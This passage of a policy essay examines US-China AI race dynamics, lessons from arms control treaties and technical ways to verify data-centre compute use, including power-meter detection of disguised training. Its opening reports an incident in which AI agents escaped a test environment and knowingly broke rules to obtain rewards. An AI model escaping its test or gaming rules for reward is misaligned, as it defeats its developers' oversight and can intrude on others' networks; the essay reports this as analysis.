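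In these incidents, unlike the spying campaign run through Anthropic's service, no person chose the targets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get the rewards they were trained to seek. An agent that breaks out of an American test could end up in a Chinese network as easily as an Australian one, and a Chinese agent could likewise end up in an American network. During a crisis, the government whose network was breached might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack.

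Both governments therefore have a reason to warn each other, and they have agreed to create a channel for reporting such incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would probably trigger a warning. Each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

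The incidents are weaker evidence that either state should limit how capable its AI becomes. Better-secured tests might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and a company can improve its own tests without an agreement. But the attack showed that a leading developer could lose control of its agents during an exercise meant to improve safety. This should raise a government's estimate of the danger somewhat, though it is little help in predicting whether a far more capable system would cause a catastrophe.

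### The case against restraint

Many people think the prize is too large to give up. President Trump has written that whoever wins AI wins. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes an essay by the venture capital firm a16z that calls Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Baker and colleagues report a similar fear in Chinese policy debates, where Beijing retreated from stricter safety proposals amid arguments that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. A government that expects to be at its rival's mercy if it loses will see a very large G and want near-certain detection before it trusts any agreement.

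Some objections to limits are only objections to one country stopping alone. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected to a proposed ban on superintelligence by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had just announced a plan to build it with more than $53 billion of investment. If the United States stopped while Alibaba carried on, it would fall behind. An agreement binding both countries would avoid this problem if each could check that the other was complying, but many opponents doubt that they could.

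The danger is also disputed. Between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers in one large survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the rest gave lower odds. But some reasons to doubt the danger are also reasons to doubt how much a state would gain by winning the race. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others expect spies to erase any lead. If they are right, losing would be much less serious, and states would have less reason to take risks to win. Racing makes most sense to someone who believes that AI will soon be powerful enough to dominate other states and that its makers will reliably control it. Both could be true, but today's agents are poor evidence that makers will have that control.

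Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn that an American race could provoke a Chinese one. If they are wrong about China, American caution would give it time to catch up. Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly recognise the danger, but their evidence is mostly opinion polls, open letters and policies from 2023 and 2024. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their model treats each state as a single decision-maker, although they acknowledge that a president facing an election may prefer quick gains. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing could personally gain a great deal from building it soon.

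I find these objections strongest against a complete halt, which would require a government to give up everything it hoped to gain because of a disputed forecast. A duty to report escaped agents, or to keep agents inside secure test systems, would require it to give up much less. A state would also gain less by breaking such a rule, so a modest chance of detection could be enough to deter it. Baker and colleagues think that a terrorist attack using AI or a near-miss could persuade rivals to accept stricter limits, as the Cuban Missile Crisis persuaded the United States and the Soviet Union. The incidents of 2026 were far less frightening than that crisis.

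## What does arms control show about agreements between enemies?

Arms control means an agreement between states to limit their weapons or the forces that use them. Such agreements are rare, although arming is expensive for everyone. In 2016 the world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries, or 2.2 percent of world output. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspections create a transparency-security trade-off that keeps states from reaching agreements. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base. Fear of cheating does not explain why agreements are so rare, because a state can prove that it is keeping its word by letting its rival's inspectors in.

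### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that might secretly build a new weapon and one that watches it. Each attempt costs the builder c and succeeds with probability s. A successful builder ends up better off by B than if its rival had caught and punished it. In return for restraint, the watching state offers concessions worth up to R, which it can afford because the deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race. The builder loses these concessions if the watcher detects the attempt, which happens with probability d, or if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then learns of the finished weapon. Leaving aside the model's discount for later periods, the builder keeps the deal if

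[s + d(1 − s)]R ≥ sB − c.

Suppose R is 10, B is 50 and c is 1. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the watcher needs at least a one in three chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the watcher needs at least a seven in eight chance. A state that can arm quickly therefore needs much closer watching.

Openness also has an upper limit, past which the watcher learns so much that it would gain more by attacking, or by arming against the weaknesses it has seen, than by keeping the deal. If that limit is a one-half chance of detection, the slow builder and its rival can agree on any level of inspection that gives a chance between a third and a half, but the fast builder and its rival cannot agree on any level. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

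Governments can watch a rival from outside its borders using satellites, intercepted communications and other methods that diplomats call national technical means. If these reveal enough, the two sides can make a deal without inspections, and the trade-off doesn't arise.

In the model, if inspections could reveal only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the monitoring state would see any violation at once and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing.

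But inspections deter cheating only if the country that finds a violation responds to it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, a rival may expect to keep whatever it gains by cheating, and better inspections will do little to deter it.

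### Battleships, bombers and mobile missiles

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their largest warships in treaties signed in Washington and London. They didn't need inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the dockyard. The treaties held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, so nobody could clearly separate civilian from military production. Intrusive inspections had worked in Germany after the First World War, but Britain refused to accept them at home because they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen. France relied on a British guarantee against German attack, and might have stopped believing in it if it had learned how low those stocks were.

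During the Cold War, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but succeeded a few years later in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites that had arrived by then. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but mobile launchers could evade them by moving at night. When talks on intermediate-range missiles began in 1980, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms.

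The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had narrower inspections. American inspectors had continuous access to one Soviet missile plant, at Votkinsk, where a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, describes how thirty Americans lived beside the plant for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The treaty eliminated a class of missiles, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned one.

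The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending. They chose the cases for their variety, and other things were changing too. Before the INF Treaty, for instance, Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader, and he was willing to overrule his generals' objections to inspections. Vaynman has since written a book on how leadership changes and social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

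### The test-ban talks of 1963

By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had spent years discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. The main difficulty was underground testing, because seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The Americans wanted the right to visit a set number of suspicious sites each year. In August 1960, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, they suggested 20 visits and Moscow offered three. The following year Moscow withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

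Both sides later moved closer. In a letter archived by the American Presidency Project, President Kennedy told the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the American figure had come down from between twelve and twenty to between eight and ten, and that he had hoped the Soviets would make a similar move from their figure of two or three. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes each side's number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. No seismologist had produced either number. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. Opponents of a ban could also point out that a country could cheat by setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity, which would muffle the shock. Nobody knew how practical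 this was, so opponents could assume it was easy and supporters could assume it was hard.

In July the negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty, along with the inspections that worried the Kremlin. They then finished in only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and each side used its own instruments to check on the other. Both sides continued testing underground for more than 25 years.

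Khrushchev may also have wanted the treaty for reasons unrelated to inspections. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reports that Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted to use it to isolate the Chinese communists. Leaving out underground tests removed an obstacle, but it does not explain why Khrushchev wanted a treaty that summer.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

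The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments suspected the truth but learned the programme's scale only after scientists defected. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

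Coe and Vaynman's theory does not explain this case well. It predicts no deal when outside monitoring is too weak to deter cheating, as it plainly was here, yet governments made one. A likely reason is that the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and did not think it was giving up much. States may sign a weak agreement because they think the weapon is of little use, and learn later that their rival thought it was useful.

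Negotiators later tried to add inspections and failed, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. The technology made these disputes harder to settle. Daley draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which is about technology with both civilian and military uses. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

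### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These checks, known as safeguards, were meant to show that nobody was diverting nuclear material to weapons. In practice, inspectors went to the places Iraq had declared and checked the material it had reported. Meanwhile, Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors regularly visited. It also hid the extent of the work from American intelligence and came very close to acquiring a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War.

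After this failure, the IAEA developed stronger powers, most of them in the 1997 Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the protocol must report much more about its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples to check for traces of secret work. Most states have accepted the protocol, but a state that wants to hide something can decline it.

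After the war, the Security Council imposed much tougher inspections on Iraq itself. Iraq still hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam's palaces and at the office that handled both his personal security and the concealment of weapons work.

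Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors to protect his own life. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

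Coe and Vaynman think that without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. That is less certain, because Washington also wanted to remove Saddam and had good reason to doubt him after Iraq's years of real concealment. But the case shows that a state can obstruct inspectors even when it has no banned weapons to hide.

### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones.

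When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the host told them how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Each side also sent the other updated totals twice a year and notified it when weapons moved. The inspectors saw only a few missiles, but a false declaration was risky because the host could not know which missile they would choose.

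The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks. Russia also stopped sending data, and the United States responded by withholding its own.

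In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia had been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads when it last reported, and might have slightly exceeded it for part of the year. American satellites and other intelligence could not settle the question. The department said inspections and data would have reduced the uncertainty but not removed it. It did not judge that Russia's violations threatened national security.

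New START expired on 5 February 2026, after almost six years without an inspection. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reported in October that Moscow and Washington had no treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals and no talks on a new one. Trump wants China to join any successor treaty, but Beijing thinks it is too early, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

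The response to Russia's violations partly supports the sceptics. Washington publicly accused Russia and withheld its own data, but stayed in the treaty for three more years. It may have had a good reason, since leaving would have freed Russia from the limits as well.

### A right to inspect that states do not use

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. Its international inspectorate, about 100 people at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, routinely visits sites that states have declared. A government that suspects another member of violating the treaty can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment but has no right to refuse the inspection. The OPCW's executive council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote.

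In almost thirty years, no government is known to have used its right to call for a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that states do not call for one when the violator has a powerful protector. An accuser may also have to reveal how it obtained its intelligence, and if the inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it.

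States accuse one another publicly even though they avoid challenge inspections. In November 2026 Britain told the OPCW's annual conference that Russia was using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, and called on the organisation to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Russia called the accusations groundless and accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals (TASS, *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*). Fear of offending a great power therefore can't be the whole reason that states avoid challenge inspections.

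### What carries over to AI

The chips that train frontier AI have some of the features that made battleships easy to limit. Large clusters need a lot of electricity, cooling and networking equipment, and governments could count many of the chips at the few firms that make them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

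Limiting what states do with a finished model would be much harder than limiting its training. Coe and Vaynman make a similar distinction for nuclear weapons. Plants that produce material for bombs are large, slow and few, whereas turning that material into a weapon is small-scale work that is easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing. Training a frontier model resembles producing the material, and adapting a copy for cyberattacks resembles making the weapon. Harack and colleagues also expect severe political difficulty in regulating AI inside weapons.

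AI agreements are harder to verify than nuclear ones because models can be copied. A state that deletes a model may still have a copy on a few storage drives, whereas it would have to replace a missile it had destroyed. Inspectors could count the missiles at a base, but they would have no hope of counting the copies of a model. Daley points out that inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model provide information but no warning. They would have to check the run while the chips were still carrying it out.

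A single cluster can also train a medical model in the morning and run military software in the afternoon. To establish the size of a training run, an inspector might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected and what traffic crosses the network. The same answers could reveal which sites do secret work and how quickly the country could mobilise its computers in a crisis. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets is severe because the secrets are in the same place as the thing to be limited. The trade-off should be milder for data centres that private firms own and use only for civilian work, especially in a country with a free press.

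Daley thinks better monitoring could make agreement harder. A government that fears spying will hand over less data, so its rival will have more doubts. Opponents of the agreement will use these doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI could worsen this cycle because it can infer secrets by combining harmless pieces of data, including data that a rival collected years earlier.

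Daley proposes designing each check so that it reveals compliance and as little else as possible, and so that the inspected side can confirm this. The covers on New START's warheads and the sensor at Votkinsk did roughly that. Engineers have proposed sensors and secure computing for data centres, but Daley considers these unproven against a hostile state.

Rules for AI would also become outdated faster than those for chemical weapons. The chemical convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI's abilities to change every 6 to 24 months. Better training methods let a developer do more with the same compute, and some models improve when they spend longer on each answer, without a new training run that could be detected. A compute threshold would therefore need frequent revision. New START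 had a joint commission for such problems, but Russia refused to attend after 2022, so a commission is useful only while both sides are willing to use it.

States may also have different motives for agreeing on AI than they had for nuclear weapons. Some nuclear agreements rested on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, which one more missile would not have changed. A state that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has less reason to accept parity. Daley therefore starts with a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them, without limiting how capable the models could become.

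### Inspections that start automatically

In a proposal from an April 2026 workshop, Andersson Sundén and colleagues seek to remove the need for an accuser. They studied 99 arrangements for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties among many states used an organisation's inspectors in 47 percent of cases. These inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did.

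One proposal for AI is an international organisation that would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use, together with information that operators volunteer. An anomaly in compute would automatically trigger an inspection under a rule agreed in advance. For example, if a site had declared enough chips to use 50 megawatts but was drawing 150, inspectors would go there even if no government had complained. A small country would therefore not have to confront a great power, and no intelligence agency would have to reveal a source.

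Someone would still have to decide what counts as an anomaly. A new cooling system or a faulty meter could set off an alarm. If the organisation checked 1,000 sites every month and 1 percent of the checks gave a false alarm, it would make 120 needless inspections a year. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, so a large agency could manage the work, but each needless inspection might expose a compliant site's secrets. A higher threshold for alarms would reduce these inspections but make cheating easier. Governments would probably bargain over the threshold, much as Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained over whether to allow seven inspections or three.

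The organisation would also need money and skilled staff. OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. In November 2026, the OPCW's director-general said the agency would pause operational work from 1 December because states had not paid about a quarter of its budget, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

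Automatic triggers would help most where governments suspect a violation but are afraid to request an inspection, but they would do little about a state that refuses to let inspectors in. New START gave each side a yearly quota of inspections that it could use whenever it liked, without accusing the other of a violation, and Russia still kept inspectors out. An AI agreement would need a penalty for refusing inspections, and governments would have to be willing to impose it on a great power.

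## What could inspectors verify in data centres a state has declared?

An inspector inside a data centre can count the chips but can't see what they are calculating. A rack serving customers looks much like one training a forbidden model. Governments have so far relied on what developers report. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but regulators get that figure from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check such figures.

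Baker and colleagues set out what inspectors would need to verify independently. Suppose a state declares that 10,000 chips in one data centre spent April training a model for medical research. Inspectors would have to confirm that this training took place and produced the declared model. They would have to test the model against the agreed rules, since a state might honestly declare a model that breaks them. They would also have to confirm that the data centre did no other large job that month. Sites the state has not declared are a separate problem.

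A host that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of spotting a false declaration but a 30 percent chance of spotting an extra job, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 30 percent.

A full declaration would include the model's weights, training code and training data, which are among an AI developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the host put them into secure computers that release little more than a pass or a fail. Once inspectors can establish which models, data and code the host used, they can check many rules in much the same way, such as a limit on training compute, a required safety test or a ban on training with weapons data.

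Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, and think each could be enough on its own if engineers and governments developed it fully. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, taps on the links between chips, and outside sensors combined with re-running samples of declared work. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

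### Security features in the chips

Many chips already have secure boot, which checks a digital signature on the system software that controls everything else when the chip starts up, and refuses to run a version that no approved party has signed. Under an agreement, the approved version would also record each job, including which code ran, on what data, and what model came out. The chip would sign this record with a secret key stored inside it, producing a certificate that anyone could check but only that chip could have made. A series of certificates would trace a model back through its whole training.

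A host might throw away the certificate for a job it wanted to hide. To help inspectors detect this, the chip could keep a count of the certificates it has issued, stored so that nobody can lower it. If the count stands at 412 and the host hands over 411 certificates, inspectors know that one is missing.

Inspectors still have to test the model without taking a copy of it, and they might do this with another feature, called Confidential Computing. Both sides first read and approve a test program. The host then supplies its encrypted model, and the inspectors supply their encrypted test questions. The chip decrypts both only inside a protected area, runs the approved program and releases a signed result. The host never sees the questions, so it can't prepare the model for them, and the inspectors never see the weights. AISI has used existing versions of the technology in a pilot with Anthropic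 and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

The weakness of this layer is that inspectors have to trust a chip they did not make, in a building the host controls. The chip's designer could have left a hidden way around its security features. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre would probably be relying on a chip designed by an American company, and American inspectors in China would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. The host also has to trust that system software with access to everything on the chip does not leak any of it.

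Inspectors could strip a random sample of chips layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the result with the official design. This destroys the chips, and the chip company would first have to disclose at least part of the design. The design may also contain unintentional flaws. Baker and colleagues recall that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

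The H100 already has counters that track how many operations it performs, which could help inspectors check a compute threshold. But Ansari considers them the weakest of three designs for metering compute against someone determined to cheat. Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and software on the chip can reach them. Ansari also argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector will find. The IAEA works on the same principle.

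### Taps on the links between chips

A second approach is to leave the AI chips alone and monitor the traffic between them. Chips that train a frontier model together constantly exchange partial results. A device called a tap, placed on a link between chips, copies a random sample of this traffic, and inspectors compare the sample with what the declared job should have produced. In training, for example, the chips have to combine their corrections to the weights after each step, so the traffic should show this exchange.

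Both sides would have to trust the tap, though neither would have to trust the other's AI chips. The host might fear that the tap was a spying device, and the inspectors might fear that the host had altered it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both states use the same simple, published design in their data centres. Each side could take apart a random selection of the devices, and the host could make sure that none was connected to the internet. Sealed cases would show whether anyone had opened the devices afterwards.

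The copied traffic could reveal the model, so inspectors can't take it off site. One solution is a trusted cluster, a small group of computers for analysing secret material. The inspectors supply the computers and guard them so that the host can't alter the results. The host controls the rooms around them, searches people as they leave and blocks radio signals. It lets large amounts of data into the cluster but allows only a short answer out. Human inspectors might remember what they had seen, so an AI system could do some of the testing instead, if it became reliable enough, and the two sides could wipe its memory afterwards.

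The volume of traffic is a serious obstacle. A link between two servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, and links between individual chips can carry ten times as much or more. Inspectors would learn most from the links between chips, but some are proprietary and others sit in the same package as the chip, so tapping them would require engineers to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would miss whatever happened inside each server.

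If the chips encrypt their traffic, as they may when using Confidential Computing, the tap records nothing useful unless the host shares the key with the trusted cluster. The first two layers can therefore interfere with each other. Even with readable traffic, nobody yet knows how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

A related proposal puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A host might be reluctant to install devices that could wreck its data centre, especially if it suspected a rival knew how to set them off.

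### Re-running some of the work and measuring the rest

Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, partly so they can restart after a fault. Inspectors could use these copies, called checkpoints, to test whether the declared training took place. They would choose one at random, load it into a trusted cluster with the declared code and data, and run the training as far as the next checkpoint. If the declaration is true, the resulting weights should be almost the same as the host's. To check a model in use, they would put a random sample of past questions to it and compare its answers with the original ones.

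Random samples can be enough to catch widespread cheating. If 5 percent of the stretches between checkpoints were false, testing 60 of them would give about a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one. If only one stretch in 1,000 were false, the chance would fall to 6 percent, so inspectors would also need tests quick enough to run on the whole record. One is to check that each checkpoint has partly memorised the data it was trained on most recently, as a real one would. Another is to make the host train on its data in a provably random order, so that it can't arrange the data to support a false record. Researchers have tried such tests in only a few experiments, and somebody may invent a forgery that passes them all.

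Honest work can also fail to match exactly when it is rerun. Computers round off long numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Baker and colleagues think that developers could make a finished model's answers exactly repeatable with little overhead, for example by using whole numbers. Training is harder to repeat exactly, though in some experiments the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

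Some of the material that inspectors would re-run belongs to other people. Questions to a model may include medical records or state secrets, and some AI companies let customers choose to have nothing stored. Hosts might store the questions for only a few days, or let large customers keep their own records until an inspector asked for them. Storage would add roughly 0.01 percent to the cost of running the model.

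Re-running can show that the declared work was real, but it can't show that the chips did nothing else. For that, inspectors could put power meters or other sensors on the equipment, work out how many hours the chips were busy, and see whether the declared work accounts for them all. Each declared job accounts for this many hours of one chip's time:

chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (a chip's maximum operations per hour × the share of that maximum it achieves).

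In the medical example, 10,000 chips working for 30 days supply 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose each chip could do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the declared training took 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations. If the chips ran at half their maximum speed, the training used 6 million chip-hours. The other 1.2 million would be enough for a secret job of about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly two-thirds of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3.

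But if the chips achieved only 42 percent of their maximum, the medical model would have taken almost the whole month, and there would be no secret job. To tell the two cases apart, inspectors need a good estimate of how efficiently the host used its chips. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly reaches around 50 percent, but that AI chips in general range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the equipment. Inspectors could model the job in detail or even help the host run it more efficiently, though helping would mean giving technical assistance to a rival. Some margin of error would remain, so inspectors could still miss a small enough job.

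This layer requires less trust in the host's equipment than the other two. Inspectors can buy sensors and computers from suppliers they trust and add both to existing data centres. The host has to trust that the sensors record only what the two sides have agreed, so it would inspect the sensors the same way as the taps.

### What a power meter can detect

The simplest outside sensor is a power meter on the cable that supplies a data centre or a row of racks. When chips train a model together, they all calculate hard, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. The power they draw therefore rises and falls regularly. Chips that answer customers' questions are busy at irregular times and usually don't produce this pattern.

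Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter could detect the beat of AI training in the power use of a data centre declared to be running only finished models. The beat speeds up and slows down, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one and chips slow down when they overheat, so a test for a fixed rhythm soon loses it. The researchers therefore used a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, which follows a faint signal as its frequency drifts. A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

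In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. Each test used five minutes of readings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of samples that contained no training. The best fixed-rhythm test detected 98 percent of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight kinds of disguise. The method still caught at least three-quarters of the five-minute samples against seven of them, and usually nearly all. The eighth, the strongest, hid training in 73 percent of samples. But real training lasts for weeks or months, so they also combined the samples from a whole day into one decision, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. This caught 44 percent of the disguised runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. Watching for longer would not have caught many more, because 25 of the 200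 simulated runs left so faint a trace that the test would probably never have raised an alarm.

Disguise also increased the compute needed for training. In small-scale training, a model trained under the strongest disguise needed 93 percent more compute to match one trained normally. A second disguise needed 267 percent more, and the day-long test still detected every run that used it, in each case within six hours. If the first figure held for large models, a secret run that would normally take three months would take almost six on the same chips, which would lengthen the breakout time. But the model used in the experiment had only 30 million weights, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, and nobody knows whether disguise would require as much extra compute at full scale.

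Two earlier studies from 2026, which Kimpson and colleagues cite, measured chips much more closely. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip and took about ten million readings a second. They could tell training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, and their method withstood many attempts to disguise the work, but not all. They measured the slowdown from four of the disguises, which ranged from 28 to 69 percent. Rahman and Tajdari used the chip's own readings of its power, memory and activity, taken once a second. Their accuracy was 98.2 percent, but it fell to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest kinds of work when the operator disguised that work. Inspectors are unlikely to get a probe onto every chip, and they may not want to rely on readings from a chip that the host controls.

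All the detection rates for the facility meter come from simulated data, because measurements from whole data centres are proprietary. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of a data centre answering questions and have not checked it against a real one. Mauricio Baker, the lead author of the six-layer framework, is also one of the study's three authors, so the study is not an independent test of his proposal. An obvious next step is to put a meter on a real data centre and have a separate team try to make it give false readings.

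The meter also detects regular beats that don't come from training. A data centre running a finished model on a large batch of documents might produce one, and so might the circuits that manage a chip's power. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the meter would detect those too, but it could not show how large they were. It would be most useful at a data centre that had promised to do no training. To learn which model the host was training, inspectors would still have to re-run samples or use one of the other layers.

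### How much do extra layers add?

Suppose each of three layers has a 60 percent chance of catching a violation. If they fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent, so together they have a 93.6 percent chance of catching it. Deterring a state with 90 to gain from cheating and 10 to lose, as in the earlier example, requires more than a 90 percent chance of detection, so the three layers together would deter it, but one alone would not.

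This assumes that the layers are independent. If all three send their findings to the same trusted cluster, and the host has found a way to corrupt it, all three could report that nothing is wrong. More generally, if any trick that defeats one layer also defeats the others, three layers miss 40 percent of violations, just as one does. Governments might then spend a great deal on extra equipment that adds no protection, while believing it has made them much safer.

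The technical layers overlap, although Baker and colleagues call their six layers largely independent. For example, the taps and the outside sensors may both depend on trusted clusters, and sealed cases protect several kinds of equipment. Inspectors could reduce the overlap by using different suppliers, different test questions and separate teams. The layers that rely on people also help, because corrupting a piece of equipment usually takes several people and any of them might reveal it.

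### False alarms

If inspectors use even a very accurate test often enough, they will falsely accuse honest states. A test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, run on each of the 288 five-minute periods in a day, would raise about three false alarms a day at a single honest data centre. The day-long test therefore combines the samples and requires much stronger evidence. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest work, which is consistent with its intended rate of 0.1 percent.

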